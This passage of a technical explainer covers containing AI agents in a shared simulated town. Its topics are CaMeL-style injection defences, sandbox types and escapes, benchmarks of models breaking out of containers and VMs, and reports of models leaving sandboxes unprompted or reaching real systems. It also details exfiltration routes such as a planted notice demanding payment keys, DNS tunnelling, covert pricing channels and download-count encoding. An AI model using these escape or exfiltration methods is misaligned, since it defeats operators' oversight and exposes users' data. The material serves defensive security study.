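Peters-Gill and colleagues tested CaMeL on systems in which one agent delegates work to others. Attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL and 0.2% of the time when every agent used it. The researchers set no policies for the tool calls, so the fixed plans provided this protection without the label checks.

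CaMeL can make agents less useful. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports that none of 629 attacks on CaMeL succeeded, but that CaMeL completed only 29 of 97 harmless tasks, while the paper's own system completed 59. *MetaPermit* (2026) found that much of CaMeL's protection came from runs that also failed at the user's task. In 4,706 of those 5,581 runs, the agent made at most two tool calls before stopping. Both papers present rival defences, and *MetaPermit* tested only one model, MiniMax-M2.7, which often failed to write a complete program. CaMeL may reduce usefulness less with models that are better at planning in code.

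*The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026), a successor to CaMeL, presents a small programming language for agents in which every value has a label. On a set of banking tasks, its agent, whose policy checks were always on, completed about as many as CaMeL did with its checks off. Turning the checks on halved CaMeL's score. The new agent resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks. The paper also includes a machine-checked proof that labelled data can't influence results it shouldn't, except by affecting whether a program finishes or where the program explicitly allows it.

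CaMeL's protection can fail when agents pass work to one another. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents that all used CaMeL. A coordinator asked a database agent for information on job applicants, then asked a messaging agent to send a summary to a colleague. A hostile instruction in the database passed through the first two agents without changing their plans. But the coordinator included the summary in its request to the messaging agent, whose planning model treated the whole request as trusted and so added a step that emailed the applicants' details to the attacker.

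They address this by sending instructions and data through separate channels and keeping the labels attached when data moves between agents. No attacks succeeded against this version. It completed fewer tasks, but the drop was modest with the strongest models. This design suits a system in which one agent directs the others. In the example town, no agent has authority over its neighbours, so everything an agent receives through `say` would count as data and could not add a step to its plan.

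### How restricted languages leak

Removing features from an ordinary language is an error-prone way to build a restricted interpreter, because the designer has to find every way a program could escape the restrictions, including any that later versions of the language add. Python once came with a module called `rexec` for running untrusted programs with a reduced set of functions. A later redesign of Python's classes gave programs new ways to reach what the module was supposed to hide. Nobody had the time or interest to fix it, so Python's developers disabled it in version 2.3, released in 2003.

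Even a program that never escapes can leak secrets despite label tracking. Garby and colleagues describe a leak in CaMeL, of a kind computer scientists have known about for decades, in which a program learns a secret from a step that doesn't run. Suppose a variable starts as "yes", and the program changes it to "no" only if an account balance is low. CaMeL labels the variable as secret when the change happens. If the balance is high, the variable stays unlabelled, but its value reveals that the balance is high. The program can then send an email that depends on this variable, and the email passes the policy check.

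Another leak came from the retry loop, ordinary Python code around CaMeL's interpreter that retries a program after a failure. Whether the policy blocks an attempt can depend on a secret, so each attempt can reveal one bit. CaMeL's label tracking doesn't cover the retry loop, so an attacker's program could repeat this and recover a 128-bit key in 128 attempts. A cap on retries would limit the leak.

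Both leaks need a program written to exploit them. CaMeL's planning model is unlikely to write one by accident, and an attacker who can only plant text in outside data can't normally reach that model. But in a shared environment, the agent's owner may be the attacker and can ask for such a program directly.

As with a shell, the town's operator can reduce the damage from an escape by running the interpreter in a separate process, under an account with no access to the ledger or other agents' memory files. If the interpreter ran inside the server's process, an escaped program could rewrite the ledger directly.

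## How sandboxes contain code, and where they fail

A sandbox limits what a running program can access, so nobody has to predict what the code will do. The program can still use the full language, whereas a restricted interpreter removes some of the language's features.

The kernel, the core of the operating system, usually enforces these limits. A program can calculate in its own memory without the kernel, but it needs the kernel to open a file, start another program or send data over a network. These requests are called system calls, and Linux has more than 300 of them. The main types of sandbox differ in which software handles these calls.

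### What each type isolates and what it shares

A process sandbox runs the agent's code on the computer's ordinary kernel but restricts what the code can see of the system. Bubblewrap, the tool that Claude Code uses on Linux, does this with namespaces, which give a group of processes its own version of the file tree, the process list or the network. The ledger is absent from the baker's namespace, rather than present but forbidden. A system-call filter makes the kernel refuse certain requests from the program, such as loading new code into the kernel.

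The sandboxed program still shares a kernel with the rest of the computer, so a flaw that gives the program the kernel's privileges defeats both the namespaces and the filter. But a process sandbox starts almost instantly and barely slows programs down. It also interrupts users much less often. Anthropic measured an 84% drop in permission prompts after adding one to Claude Code.

Process sandboxes can be awkward to set up inside other sandboxes. *Package Manager Sandboxing* (Nesbitt, 2026) describes how Homebrew, a program for installing software, adopted Bubblewrap on Linux in June 2026 and by July had replaced it with Landlock, a kernel feature that also works inside Docker containers without special privileges. Homebrew's developers say in their release notes that sandboxing "mainly limits accidental damage" and can't make untrusted software safe to run.

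A container (Docker's are the best known) uses the same kernel features to present what looks like a complete Linux system, with its own files, network settings and limits on memory and processor time. An agent can install software there and even act as root. However, containers on one computer share its kernel and depend on the privileged software that creates and manages them. A flaw in either, or a careless setting, can let an agent out. Containers add modest overhead, mostly disk space and a short wait at the start.

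A user-space kernel adds a second kernel between the agent's code and the real one. Google's gVisor, for instance, is an ordinary program that answers system calls itself and makes a much smaller set of calls to the host (the computer running the sandbox). An attacker usually has to find one flaw in gVisor and another in the few host functions it still uses. Anthropic runs Claude's code on claude.ai this way. Each system call takes longer, so programs that open thousands of small files slow down noticeably. Some programs fail because gVisor doesn't reproduce every Linux feature.

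A virtual machine goes further and gives the agent's code its own full kernel, called the guest kernel. A hypervisor uses processor features to isolate the guest from the host. An agent that exploits the guest kernel controls only the guest. To escape, it has to find a flaw in the hypervisor, the processor or the software that emulates disks, network cards and screens. AWS's Firecracker emulates very few devices, so there are fewer places to look for flaws, and it starts in a fraction of a second. Each virtual machine still needs memory for its own kernel.

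Virtual machines also cause practical problems. Many cloud computers are themselves virtual machines and can't run another one inside. Willison (2026), a programmer who has tested many sandboxes for his blog, ran into this when he asked a Claude agent to try out a virtual machine sandbox. The agent was already running in a Firecracker virtual machine that didn't support nesting, so it ran the tests on GitHub's servers instead. Anthropic's desktop product Claude Cowork uses a full virtual machine, and companies complained that their security software couldn't monitor what happened inside it.

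*Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues, 2026) reports that the largest hosting companies typically use gVisor or small virtual machines, while much open-source agent software relies on standard Docker containers. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre considers a hypervisor the bare minimum and recommends a container inside it to remove unneeded privileges. Anthropic lets Claude Code users choose among options ranging from a sandbox around each command to a separate virtual machine.

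### A shell inside, a command API at the border

In a shared world, an operator can combine sandboxes with a command API. Each agent gets a shell in its own sandbox, and the world runs outside all of them. Agents can reach the world only through the API's commands.

In the example town, the baker's sandbox would hold its shell, its private memory file and a small program called `town`. When the baker types `town give carpenter 30`, the program sends the request to the server, which handles the payment as before. The earlier one-line attack on the ledger would fail because the ledger isn't in the sandbox. Even as root inside the sandbox, the baker couldn't change the server's files. It could still write a program to sort 500 notices or read a scanned invoice, the kind of private work on which agents with shells did much better in the tests by Mak and colleagues.

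The proof that the town keeps 1,000 coins now covers agents with shells, provided no agent escapes its sandbox onto a machine where it can access the ledger. The operator should therefore run the server on a different computer from the sandboxes. An escaped agent might then read its neighbours' files, but it would still have to send the server valid commands to move coins.

In *Is this machine playing?*, Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026) built a world along these lines to see what agents do when nobody gives them a task. Coding assistants, which normally work in a terminal, each controlled a body on a simulated island with twelve cubes, a rock and a ring. An agent could write and run programs in its own workspace, but could affect the island only through six commands: move, jump, stop, pick up, place and throw. One agent wrote a script that laid out the cubes as a Christmas tree. The main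 experiment ran 13 Claude Opus 4.7 agents for 30 hours, each alone on its own copy of the island.

The researchers isolated every agent from the simulator's source code, the other runs and the internet. An agent with access to the source code could have looked up the island's physics instead of discovering it, and an agent that found another run could have copied its notes. Either would have ruined the comparison between 13 separate histories, even though every object would still have followed the simulator's rules.

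A command API confines agents to what the world's code permits, which can be more than its designers intended. On the island, agents had only six commands, yet some found an effective technique that the designers hadn't known their simulator allowed. That discovery was welcome, but in the coin ledger, agents might have discovered the self-payment bug instead.

*World Agent* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) separates the world from the model in the same way, but its model has to keep a whole world running as a story unfolds instead of playing one character. Only the engine, the program that runs the world, can write the official state, and the model sends it requests. The engine checks that each request has a valid structure and applies each write completely or not at all, but it does not check whether the events make sense. For example, if a guard needs a courier's card to open a gate,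 the model can open the gate without recording the card's handover.

Models often made mistakes of this kind. GLM 5.3 Flash, Qwen-3.8 Flash and DeepSeek v4.1 Flash scored about 0.74 to 0.75 out of 1 for making the required events happen, but only 0.57 to 0.63 for getting relations such as cause and order right between those events. The benchmark's engine deliberately omits these checks to test the models. An operator who wants the card rule enforced has to write it into the engine, because storing the state separately protects it only from direct editing.

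The designer also has to decide where to run the agent's loop. Anthropic first ran Cowork's loop inside the virtual machine, but any failure at startup left the user with an agent that couldn't respond, so the company moved the loop outside and kept code execution inside. Willison recommends the same split, which he calls an external sandbox. The split adds a risk if the outer software can also run commands outside the sandbox. Claude Code's outer process can do this, and Anthropic acknowledges that a persuasive injected prompt or a tired user's click can make it run something without the sandbox.

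### Known flaws and wrong settings

Marchand and colleagues, at the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, measured how well models can break out of containers. They built 18 containers, each with a known weakness, and told the model to escape and read a file on the virtual machine hosting the container. Some weaknesses were settings that gave the container too many privileges, and others were old flaws in the kernel or the container software. An expert rated the difficulty of each task from 1 to 5, and every model had five attempts at each task.

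GPT-5 succeeded in 50% of its attempts, Claude Opus 4.5 in 49% and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 in 18%. Both leading models did well on the easy tasks, which mostly involved wrong settings found in hurried prototypes. Each succeeded 40% of the time at the middle level, and neither solved any task at the two hardest levels. An attempt often cost about a dollar, so an attacker could afford many.

These figures soon went out of date. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, solved each of the 18 tasks at least once in five attempts. It had 40 times the token budget of the earlier models, so the improvement isn't due to the model alone. In all 14 of its failed attempts, the sandbox had stopped responding, typically because the agent's own attack had crashed it.

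Every container in the study had a deliberate weakness, so the results don't show how often models escape from a container without one. The study did, by accident, test a barrier that the researchers had meant to be secure. During development, models found four unplanned routes around the intended weaknesses, two of which used unchanged default login details on the surrounding virtual machine. The researchers closed these routes before the final runs.

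Wrong settings have also let agents reach real systems. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations from test environments. According to Miner (2026), in *“The AI Escaped” Is Four Different Stories*, the prompt told Claude that it had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner meant that the machines were connected. Claude therefore did not have to bypass any barrier to get online. In one incident, it eventually recognised that a system was real but continued. Anthropic found these incidents in six of the 141,006 runs it reviewed, months after the earliest had happened, and promised to check every route to the internet before future tests.

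### Breaking out of ordinary virtual machines

An operator can correct settings and install updates, but can't patch flaws that nobody has found yet. Trail of Bits' *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents* (2026) describes how one researcher asked GPT 5.6-Cyber to escape from the kind of virtual machine he normally used as a sandbox. The virtual machine ran on QEMU, a widely used program that can imitate many devices.

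The researcher counts three escapes, though the first was strictly a near miss. The agent built an attack on a recently disclosed kernel flaw within about an hour, but the attack froze the host before it worked. After he updated the kernel, the agent escaped through flaws in a networking library that his version of Linux hadn't fixed. He then built the newest versions of QEMU and the library himself, with only the features he needed. Over a run of roughly 12 hours, the agent escaped again by combining four flaws, three of them previously unknown.

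The same agent failed to escape from Firecracker, though it froze that machine too. The researcher thinks it might have succeeded with more time. He recommends fast updates, few privileges, active monitoring, a limit on how long each agent runs, and systems built for isolation. The security expert Bruce Schneier is also pessimistic about ordinary virtual machines, and writes in *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent* (2026) that using one to contain an agent "won't work."

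The experiment used only one researcher's computer, and parts of the setup helped the agent. He had switched off the kernel's protections against processor flaws, though the final attack didn't depend on this. The agent also ran on the host, with remote access to the virtual machine, so it could examine the system from outside. The experiment is still good evidence that a capable agent can defeat a common, up-to-date virtual machine if it has hours to work. The single failed attempt on Firecracker is much weaker evidence of how long Firecracker would withstand attack.

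A product's virtual machine has also failed. SC Media UK's *AI agent escapes VM sandbox via Linux zero-day vulnerability* reports that researchers at Accomplish AI used a Linux flaw to get the Cowork agent out of its virtual machine and into the host Mac. The headline's term "zero-day" is misleading, because the kernel's developers had fixed the flaw in mid-June, some weeks before the report. In May, Anthropic had written that two of Cowork's six isolation mechanisms would still work against an agent with root access in the virtual machine. The escape suggests that an agent controlling the virtual machine could do more than the design assumed. Anthropic has since made Cowork run in the cloud by default.

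Fixing a kernel usually means restarting it, so the operator of a town that is supposed to run for months must either interrupt it or leave it on a kernel with published flaws. If all ten sandboxes run on one computer, even a failed escape attempt can stop the whole town, because it may freeze that computer.

### How often agents leave without being asked

In both of these studies the researchers told the agent to escape. Anthropic built another test, Siren, to see what models do when leaving the sandbox would make an ordinary task easier. *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes giving Claude models routine tasks in deliberately weakened sandboxes, with something useful placed outside. A Chinese news report, *Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统* (杨, 2026), says the test used 26 faulty sandboxes and more than 1,700 scenarios. The sandboxes ranged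 from Linux namespaces to virtual machines, and the bait included files, login details and imitation internet services. The instructions sometimes stressed urgency or asked for a thorough search, but they never told or allowed the model to leave.

*Anthropic's Siren Test Catches Claude Slipping Out of Its Sandbox* (Faisal, 2026) also reports that the newest models, Mythos 5.2 and the Claude 5.5 series, reached outside their sandboxes or tried to in 21 to 32% of scenarios. They used what they found without a reasonable claim to permission in only 0.6 to 1.6%, compared with 25.8% for Mythos 5 and 12.7% for Mythos 5.1. Anthropic hasn't fully established why the newer models did better, but its researchers think training on respecting boundaries may have helped.

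Attempts to reach outside the sandbox fell by 68 to 96% when the prompt described the sandbox and its limits and told the model to stop and report if it lacked permission. When Anthropic also added a tool for reporting holes and the automatic check that Claude Code runs on actions to this prompt, unauthorised use fell to zero for five models and to 0.1% for Mythos 5.

Anthropic warns against treating these rates as the real-world risk, because the scenarios were designed to tempt the models and the models ran without the safeguards of real products. The rates also describe agents instructed by an honest operator. In a shared town, an owner might want an agent to escape, and a prompt about limits won't constrain that owner. The town's operator should still write the prompt, since it takes little effort and many escapes would begin with an agent that didn't know its limits.

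### Getting out without breaking anything

A sandbox separates the programs and files inside it from everything outside, but not from one another. If the operator puts all ten agents in one sandbox, the host is safe from them, but the baker can open the clerk's memory file, stop the carpenter's programs or fill their shared disk. Separate accounts inside the sandbox would help until one agent became root. To protect the agents from each other, the operator therefore needs a sandbox for each, even though ten virtual machines use more memory than one.

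An agent can also get commands run outside its sandbox by writing files. Miner describes findings that Pillar Security published in July 2026 about four coding agents (Cursor, Codex CLI, Gemini CLI and Google's Antigravity). The agent wrote a file inside the project folder, where it was allowed to write, and trusted software outside the sandbox later treated the file as something to run. None of the attacks broke the sandbox itself. In Cursor, the agent wrote a command into a settings file, and the editor ran it with the user's full permissions when the agent finished its turn. Cursor fixed this in version 3.0.0.

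Claude Code had a related weakness with files from strangers. A project downloaded for review could include a settings file containing a command, and Claude Code ran that command before asking whether the user trusted the folder. Links between files also need care, because a link inside a permitted folder can point to a file outside it. Anthropic therefore advises following every link to its real destination before checking whether access is allowed.

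The town's operator could make the same mistake with a routine maintenance job, such as a nightly script on the host that collects the agents' memory files and runs any program named `summary` it finds in them. Even if every sandbox worked perfectly, the baker could run code on the host by writing a file with that name. Software outside the sandboxes should treat everything that comes from them as plain data. Anyone who needs to run a file that an agent wrote should run it in another sandbox.

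### Whether stronger walls would be enough

In *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?* (September 2026), the cryptographer Matthew Green discusses agents that influence one another while each stays in its own sandbox. He presents himself mainly as a judge of other people's arguments. He starts with OpenAI's containment failure that year, in which agents in separate sandboxes used a shared package server to leave messages for one another.

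Green, quoted by Willison, argues that the parts of a worm, a program that copies itself from one computer to the next, now exist for agents. They are text that takes control of an agent that reads it, and an agent that passes the text on. OpenAI's researchers had published evidence that models will spread self-copying instructions, though Green knew of no case outside a test. The agents at OpenAI had also left each other instructions that changed their behavior. If email, chat and shared documents took the place of the package server, he reasons, personal agents with separate owners would have "exactly the ingredients that a worm needs".

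Other writers put more of the blame for the OpenAI incident on the quality of the sandbox. In July the security researcher Thomas Ptacek said that an open-weight model from 2025 could have managed this kind of escape with suitable software around it. He thought people were surprised only because they assumed OpenAI had better sandboxes. A week after Green's post, Whiteley (2026) argued in *The AI escape is a red herring* that the real problem is telling a good sandbox from a bad one.

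Both points apply to the agents' route to the internet, which a better sandbox might have closed. They don't address Green's argument about messages, because an agent can write to a service it is allowed to use without leaving its sandbox. OpenAI could have made the package server read-only, since its purpose was to supply software, but the example town's notice board has to let agents write to it because its purpose is to let them influence one another.

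One weakness in Green's comparison is that the agents at OpenAI were working for one company, often on similar tasks, so a note from one was likely to be useful to another. Personal agents serve different people, so they have less reason to follow each other's notes. How much this would slow a worm depends on how well models resist hostile text, and no sandbox controls that.

CoSAI, an industry coalition on AI security, also distinguishes between reaching a resource and having authority over it. It discusses a gym's booking agent that had permission to call a service, with no limit on whose reservations it could change. A sandbox could have blocked the service altogether but couldn't have distinguished one member's booking from another's. In the town, the server makes this finer check when it lets the baker spend only the baker's coins.

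### What a reset can undo

Deleting a sandbox and starting again from a clean copy ends forgotten background programs, empties a full disk and discards altered system files, including shell settings that can carry an attack from one session to the next. An agent also loses any progress it had made towards an escape, unless notes on that progress survive elsewhere. Trail of Bits recommends a fresh environment for every use, and claude.ai provides one for each session. Anthropic acknowledges the drawback that Claude has no lasting workspace there.

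In the island study, the software restored the island to its starting state every hour and cleared the model's working context, but left the agent's workspace alone. When one agent threw the ring into the sea, the next reset brought it back. The same agent had also recorded as fact that the rock could not be placed, and that note survived the resets until the agent happened to try again and found that it was wrong. In later tests, Cloos and colleagues found that deleting a false belief from an agent's memory improved its performance, while deleting notes on a technique made it worse at tasks that needed the technique.

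A planted instruction would survive just as an honest mistake would. The island agents' workspaces also kept the programs the agents had written, so a harmful script could have survived every hourly reset.

The town could rebuild each agent's sandbox every night and keep only its memory file, stored as text that no program runs. This would remove hidden programs, but the baker's model would still read the file and might act on a bad line in it. Wiping the memory files would remove the bad line, but also every promise and debt the agents had recorded. Restoring an old copy of the ledger would be worse, because it would cancel honest payments, as the carpenter's repair did in the earlier example. The operator needs a history of the memory files and the ledger that shows who wrote each entry and when, so that someone can correct a single entry and trace its effects.

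## How data leaves through permitted network routes

If a sandbox has an open network connection, an agent can upload any file it can read without escaping the sandbox, even when the kernel or hypervisor works as designed. *A sandbox without a network boundary is only half a sandbox* (Tuttle, 2026) argues that an operator has to control these network routes as carefully as it isolates the code. Tuttle was writing for Vercel, a hosting company that sells sandboxes, but the argument doesn't depend on Vercel's product.

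### The lethal trifecta

An attacker can use prompt injection to steal data when one agent can read private data, reads text the attacker could have written, and can send information out. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) gave this combination its name.

The example town's clerk has all three. Its memory file contains the secret key to its owner's payment account, it reads a notice board where any agent can post, and it can post there itself. Suppose an attacker posts a notice that all members must confirm their accounts by posting their payment keys. If the clerk obeys, it copies the key from its memory file to the board, where the attacker reads it.

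Removing any one of the three stops this attack. If the key is on the server, behind the `pay_bill` command suggested earlier, the clerk has no key to post. If the clerk never reads notices or messages, the attacker can't give it instructions. If the clerk can read but can't post, send messages or make payments, it may try to obey the notice, but nobody will receive the key. The first remedy disrupts the clerk's work least, because the clerk can still pay bills without access to the key, while the other two would cut it off from its neighbours.

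Willison lists successful attacks of this kind on products from Microsoft, Google, OpenAI, Slack and others, and says that the vendors usually responded by blocking the route the data had taken. Users can easily recreate the problem by connecting tools from different sources, and sometimes a single tool is enough. GitHub's official MCP server let an agent read both private code and public issues, which anyone can write, and create pull requests (proposed changes to code) that could leak the private code.

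Willison wrote in June 2025 that a model would very probably follow an instruction hidden in a web page. Newer models resist such instructions much better, but persistent attackers still succeed too often to rely on that resistance in an agent that holds a key for months.

In a shared, long-running environment, the three parts of the trifecta don't have to come together at the same time or in the same agent. The clerk might copy a hostile notice into its memory on Monday and receive the key on Thursday. It could then pass the key to the carpenter, who can send it out with a timber order. The operator therefore has to look for the trifecta across the whole town.

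The trifecta also covers only theft by someone who plants text for the agent to read. An agent whose owner wants to steal a neighbour's data needs only access to the data and a way to send it out. Blocking that route doesn't prevent other damage, since a tricked agent could still delete its notes.

### Why secrecy is harder to guarantee than integrity

The operator can check that the town still has 1,000 coins just by looking at the ledger. If the total ever differs, that one run proves that something has broken the rule.

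A leak may not be visible in any single run. Suppose the clerk holds a secret key and offers a box of envelopes for 7 coins. If it would have asked for 7 coins whatever the key was, the price reveals nothing about the key. But if 7 encodes the first part of the key, and the clerk would have asked for 12 with a different key, the same offer is a leak. To tell these cases apart, the operator has to compare what happened with what would have happened if the key had been different.

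In *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973), Butler Lampson asked how a customer could let someone else's program work on private data without the program passing the data on. The program could write the data to a file or send it in a message, and an operating system can block both. But it could also encode the data in the bill for its services, or alternate between heavy calculation and heavy disk use so that another program on the same computer could read the pattern from changes in speed. Lampson called this last kind of route a covert channel. His most secure solution was total isolation, in which the program may not call any other program, but this would prevent agents in a shared town from trading.

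Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer gave the comparison between runs an exact form in *Security Policies and Security Models* (1982). Let $w$ be a sequence of commands sent by all the agents, and let $w^{-}$ be the same sequence without the clerk's commands. Let $V(w)$ be everything the carpenter observes when the server carries out $w$. The clerk does not interfere with the carpenter if

$$V(w) = V(w^{-}) \quad \text{for every sequence } w.$$

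Under this condition, called noninterference, the carpenter observes the same things whether or not the clerk does anything, so the carpenter can't learn anything from the clerk. Even a single payment from the clerk would break the condition by changing how much money the carpenter has, so full noninterference between agents would rule out all trade.

The operator can ask for a weaker guarantee that protects only the key. Let $V(k)$ now be everything the other agents observe when the clerk's key is $k$. The key stays secret if $V(k) = V(k')$ for every pair of keys $k$ and $k'$. Language models choose their words partly at random, so the equality has to hold between the probabilities of each possible observation rather than between single records.

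If the key is stored on the server, which uses it in one command, the operator may be able to prove that nothing the agents see, including the reply to that command, depends on which valid key it is. If the clerk's model has read the key, no comparable proof is available, because nobody can show that 40 characters in a model's input have no effect on the prices it later sets. The label tracking of Garby and colleagues avoids this difficulty by treating anything computed from a secret as secret too, but a clerk that had read its key could then no longer post freely.

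Tests can catch only crude leaks. The operator could run two copies of the town with different keys and compare the clerk's notices. This would reveal a clerk that posts its key in full, but normal variation in the model's prices could hide a subtler code.

### How many commands it takes to leak a key

If an operator can't rule out a leak, it is still useful to know how fast data could get out. Suppose the clerk's key has 40 characters, each chosen at random from 64 symbols. There are $64^{40} = 2^{240}$ possible keys, so the key contains 240 bits of information.

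The original `post` command accepts 500 characters of free text, so the clerk can leak the whole key in one notice, even disguised as a shopping list or a poem. Suppose the operator replaces the free text with a form that accepts only a price from 1 to 16 coins for one fixed product. Each notice then shows one of 16 possible prices and carries at most $\log_2 16 = 4$ bits, so the clerk needs $240 / 4 = 60$ notices to leak its key.

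The clerk's other choices can also carry data, which raises the rate. The table shows how many notices the clerk would need if readers could also see which of eight products it was selling, or the hour it posted.

| What the clerk can vary | Visible outcomes | Bits per notice | Notices needed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Price | 16 | 4 | 60 |
| Price and product | 128 | 7 | 35 |
| Price and hour of posting | 384 | 8.6 | 28 |

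A narrow command API therefore slows a leak but does not stop it. A shell with open network access could send the key in a single request. With a limit of one notice a day and no choice except the price, the leak takes 60 days. That is a long time for an attacker to go unnoticed, but it is well within the running time of a town that operates for months.

The operator can use this delay to replace the key before all of it leaks. If the clerk's owner changes it every 30 days, 30 notices reveal at most 120 bits of each key, and the attacker would still have to guess among $2^{120}$ possibilities. But if the hour of posting is visible, 30 notices can carry about 257 bits, more than the whole key. The server could hide the hour by publishing all the day's notices together at noon.

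Every command that others can observe adds to the amount of data that can leak. If the clerk can also pay an accomplice between 1 and 16 coins each day, it leaks 8 bits a day instead of 4 and finishes on the thirtieth day. The accomplice can return the coins so that the clerk doesn't run out, and the total number of coins in the town never changes.

These figures are upper limits because they assume that the clerk uses the best possible code and that the receiver knows it, which is realistic if the hostile notice explains the code. A rate limit is useful for protecting long keys and large files, but much less so for short secrets. It can't protect a yes-or-no answer, such as whether the clerk's owner plans to sell a house, because the answer is a single bit and one price can reveal it.

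### Deciding which connections to allow

In a town where agents act only through the server's commands, the operator can count the visible outcomes, but this is no longer possible once an agent has a shell in a sandbox with network access. The operator then has to control outbound traffic, usually starting by denying every connection not explicitly allowed.

Vercel's manual page *Sandbox firewall* describes a firewall that runs on the host, outside the agent's virtual machine, so an agent with root access inside the machine can't switch it off. Customers can allow all outgoing traffic, deny all of it, or list what to allow. The default allows everything, so the firewall doesn't protect against exfiltration if the customer hasn't chosen a policy.

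An agent that can look up domain names can send data out even when ordinary connections are blocked. Before a program connects to a website, it asks the Domain Name System (DNS) for the site's numerical address. An agent can hide data in the name it looks up. DNS servers pass the query on until it reaches the server responsible for that name, which may belong to the attacker. One lookup can hold the clerk's entire key. *Cracks in the Bedrock* (Hadad, 2026) demonstrates this technique, called DNS tunnelling, in AgentCore, Amazon's service for running agents, using a sandbox that was supposed to isolate agents from the network. Vercel's strictest setting blocks DNS as well, but a policy that lists only numerical address ranges leaves DNS open, even if all those addresses are on a private network.

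Most agents need some network connections, for example to download software or query a database, so the operator makes an allowlist of destinations. When the agent's program starts an encrypted connection, it sends the name of the site it wants unencrypted. Vercel's firewall reads this name and, if it is on the allowlist, passes the connection through without decrypting it.

However, the program supplies that name itself. Large hosting networks serve many sites from the same machines, so a program can give an approved name and then, inside the encrypted connection, request another site on the same network. Many of these networks reject such requests, but Vercel's firewall doesn't prevent them by default. Vercel advises customers to list specific hostnames whose servers host no other sites.

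### Inspecting the requests themselves

For finer control, the operator can send traffic through a proxy, a program that receives requests and forwards only those it accepts. The proxy has to decrypt each request before deciding, so programs in the sandbox must trust a certificate the operator controls. Vercel creates a separate certificate authority for each sandbox and discards it when the sandbox stops.

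A proxy can limit an agent to submitting results to one address on a site. It can also remove sensitive fields and keep a log. But its rules are easy to get wrong. In Vercel's system, a rule can apply to a particular path on a site, such as every address that starts with `/v1/`, and determine what happens to matching requests, for example whether to add a password. Requests that don't match still go straight to the site unless the customer adds a final rule that rejects them.

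A proxy that inspects outgoing requests can recognise a key that an agent sends in plain form, but it can't tell when an ordinary-looking request encodes part of the key. For example, an agent could search for envelopes at 7 coins, using the number 7 to send four bits of the key.

Tuttle also recommends changing permissions as the work proceeds. An agent can download the software it needs before it has any private data. The operator then closes the network and hands over the data. The agent never has private data and an open connection at the same time, which prevents the trifecta. This suits a single job better than a town that runs for months, because the agent will need new software later, when its memory file may already contain private data.

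### Keeping passwords outside the sandbox

Anyone who copies a key from inside a sandbox can use it long after the sandbox is gone. Like the JavaScript runtime that Varda and Pai describe, Vercel's firewall prevents this by adding the key to requests after they leave the agent's environment. It adds the key only to requests going to the right destination. Cloudflare (2026) describes a similar system for its own sandboxes, which can add a different key for each sandbox. With such a system, the town's operator could give each agent its own account with a timber supplier and replace the keys without changing anything inside the sandboxes.

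The agent can still misuse the account, for instance by putting private data in one of its owner's public online documents. The operator therefore has to limit what the account itself can do.

The software that handles the keys also has to be secure. Endor Labs' *CVE-2026-136998* describes a flaw in Docker Sandboxes, a product for running coding agents. A malicious agent kit that a developer had once approved could send the developer's real key for Anthropic, OpenAI or GitHub to an attacker. Docker fixed the flaw in version 0.55.0.

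### How approved destinations pass data on

An allowlist controls where a connection goes, but the approved site may let other people see what arrives. Lasso Security's researchers took sensitive data out of OpenShell, Nvidia's sandbox for AI agents, under its default configuration, according to eSecurity Planet's *NVIDIA NemoClaw Research Highlights AI Sandbox Exfiltration Risks*. They used services and programs that the policy allowed, including GitHub and npm, a public registry of JavaScript packages. Anyone can open a GitHub account, so a rule that allows traffic to GitHub also allows traffic to an attacker's account.

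Letting agents read from such sites but not write to them can fail as a safeguard, as a flaw in Claude Code shows. Anthropic had approved the whole of Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models and data, so the agent's WebFetch tool could retrieve any page there without asking the user, even if the user had set tighter limits on the agent's tools.

OSV's *CVE-2026-54316* (2026) explains how an attacker could exploit this. Hugging Face counts downloads of the files in each repository. An attacker could create repositories there and plant instructions in something that Claude Code would read. The agent would then download certain files in a pattern that encoded private data, which the attacker would recover from the download counts. In the simplest encoding, each file stands for one bit, and the agent downloads it only if that bit is 1. A random key like the clerk's would need 240 countable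 files but only about 120 downloads, because about half of its bits would be 1.

The agent only reads files and never contacts a server that the attacker runs. The record lists the flaw partly as a covert storage channel, which is a hidden route that uses a stored value, in this case a counter. WebFetch is a named tool that takes a web address as its argument, so a command API with no shell could have the same weakness. An argument that accepts any address on a large site has far more possible values than the 16 prices in the town's form.

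The flaw affected versions from 0.2.54 until Anthropic fixed it in 2.1.163, and was rated medium severity, 6.0 out of 10. GitLab credits the security company Novee with reporting it. The attacker also needed a way to get hostile text in front of the agent, and a public GitHub issue could provide one. According to SC Media, Novee's researchers had found that instructions in such issues could take control of coding agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI.

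An agent can also leak data by making an approved server contact the attacker. *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape* (Smalley, 2026), an article on the news site The Record, reports that the security company AIR published a flaw that allows this in Vercel's sandbox in October 2026. The agent sends a specially made digital certificate to a server on the allowlist. When that server processes the certificate, it sends a request containing the stolen data to a server that the attacker controls. This probably works because certificates can contain web addresses for the recipient to consult when checking them.

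The firewall detects only a connection to an approved destination. Niv Hoffman, AIR's co-founder, called the leak very hard to patch and said Vercel had told AIR it needed time to find a solution. AIR had found no evidence that anyone had used the flaw in an attack but couldn't rule it out. A proxy that ends the agent's encrypted connection and opens its own might help, because the agent's certificate would go no further than the proxy. But that would break programs that need a certificate to authenticate.

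Two months earlier, Tuttle had listed several routes that sandbox designers overlook, including DNS, empty allowlists that allow everything, and trusted package services, but not misuse of certificates. The agents in OpenAI's containment failure got out through a package proxy on their allowlist. GitLab (2026) points out that any system running code behind a list of permitted destinations has the same structure.

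Before approving a destination, an operator should ask who runs it and who can observe the effects of a request there. If agents need certain public files, the operator can copy them to a private server before any agent requests them. If the server instead fetched each file from the public site on first request, the agent's choices would still change the public download counts.

### Connections that nobody knew were open

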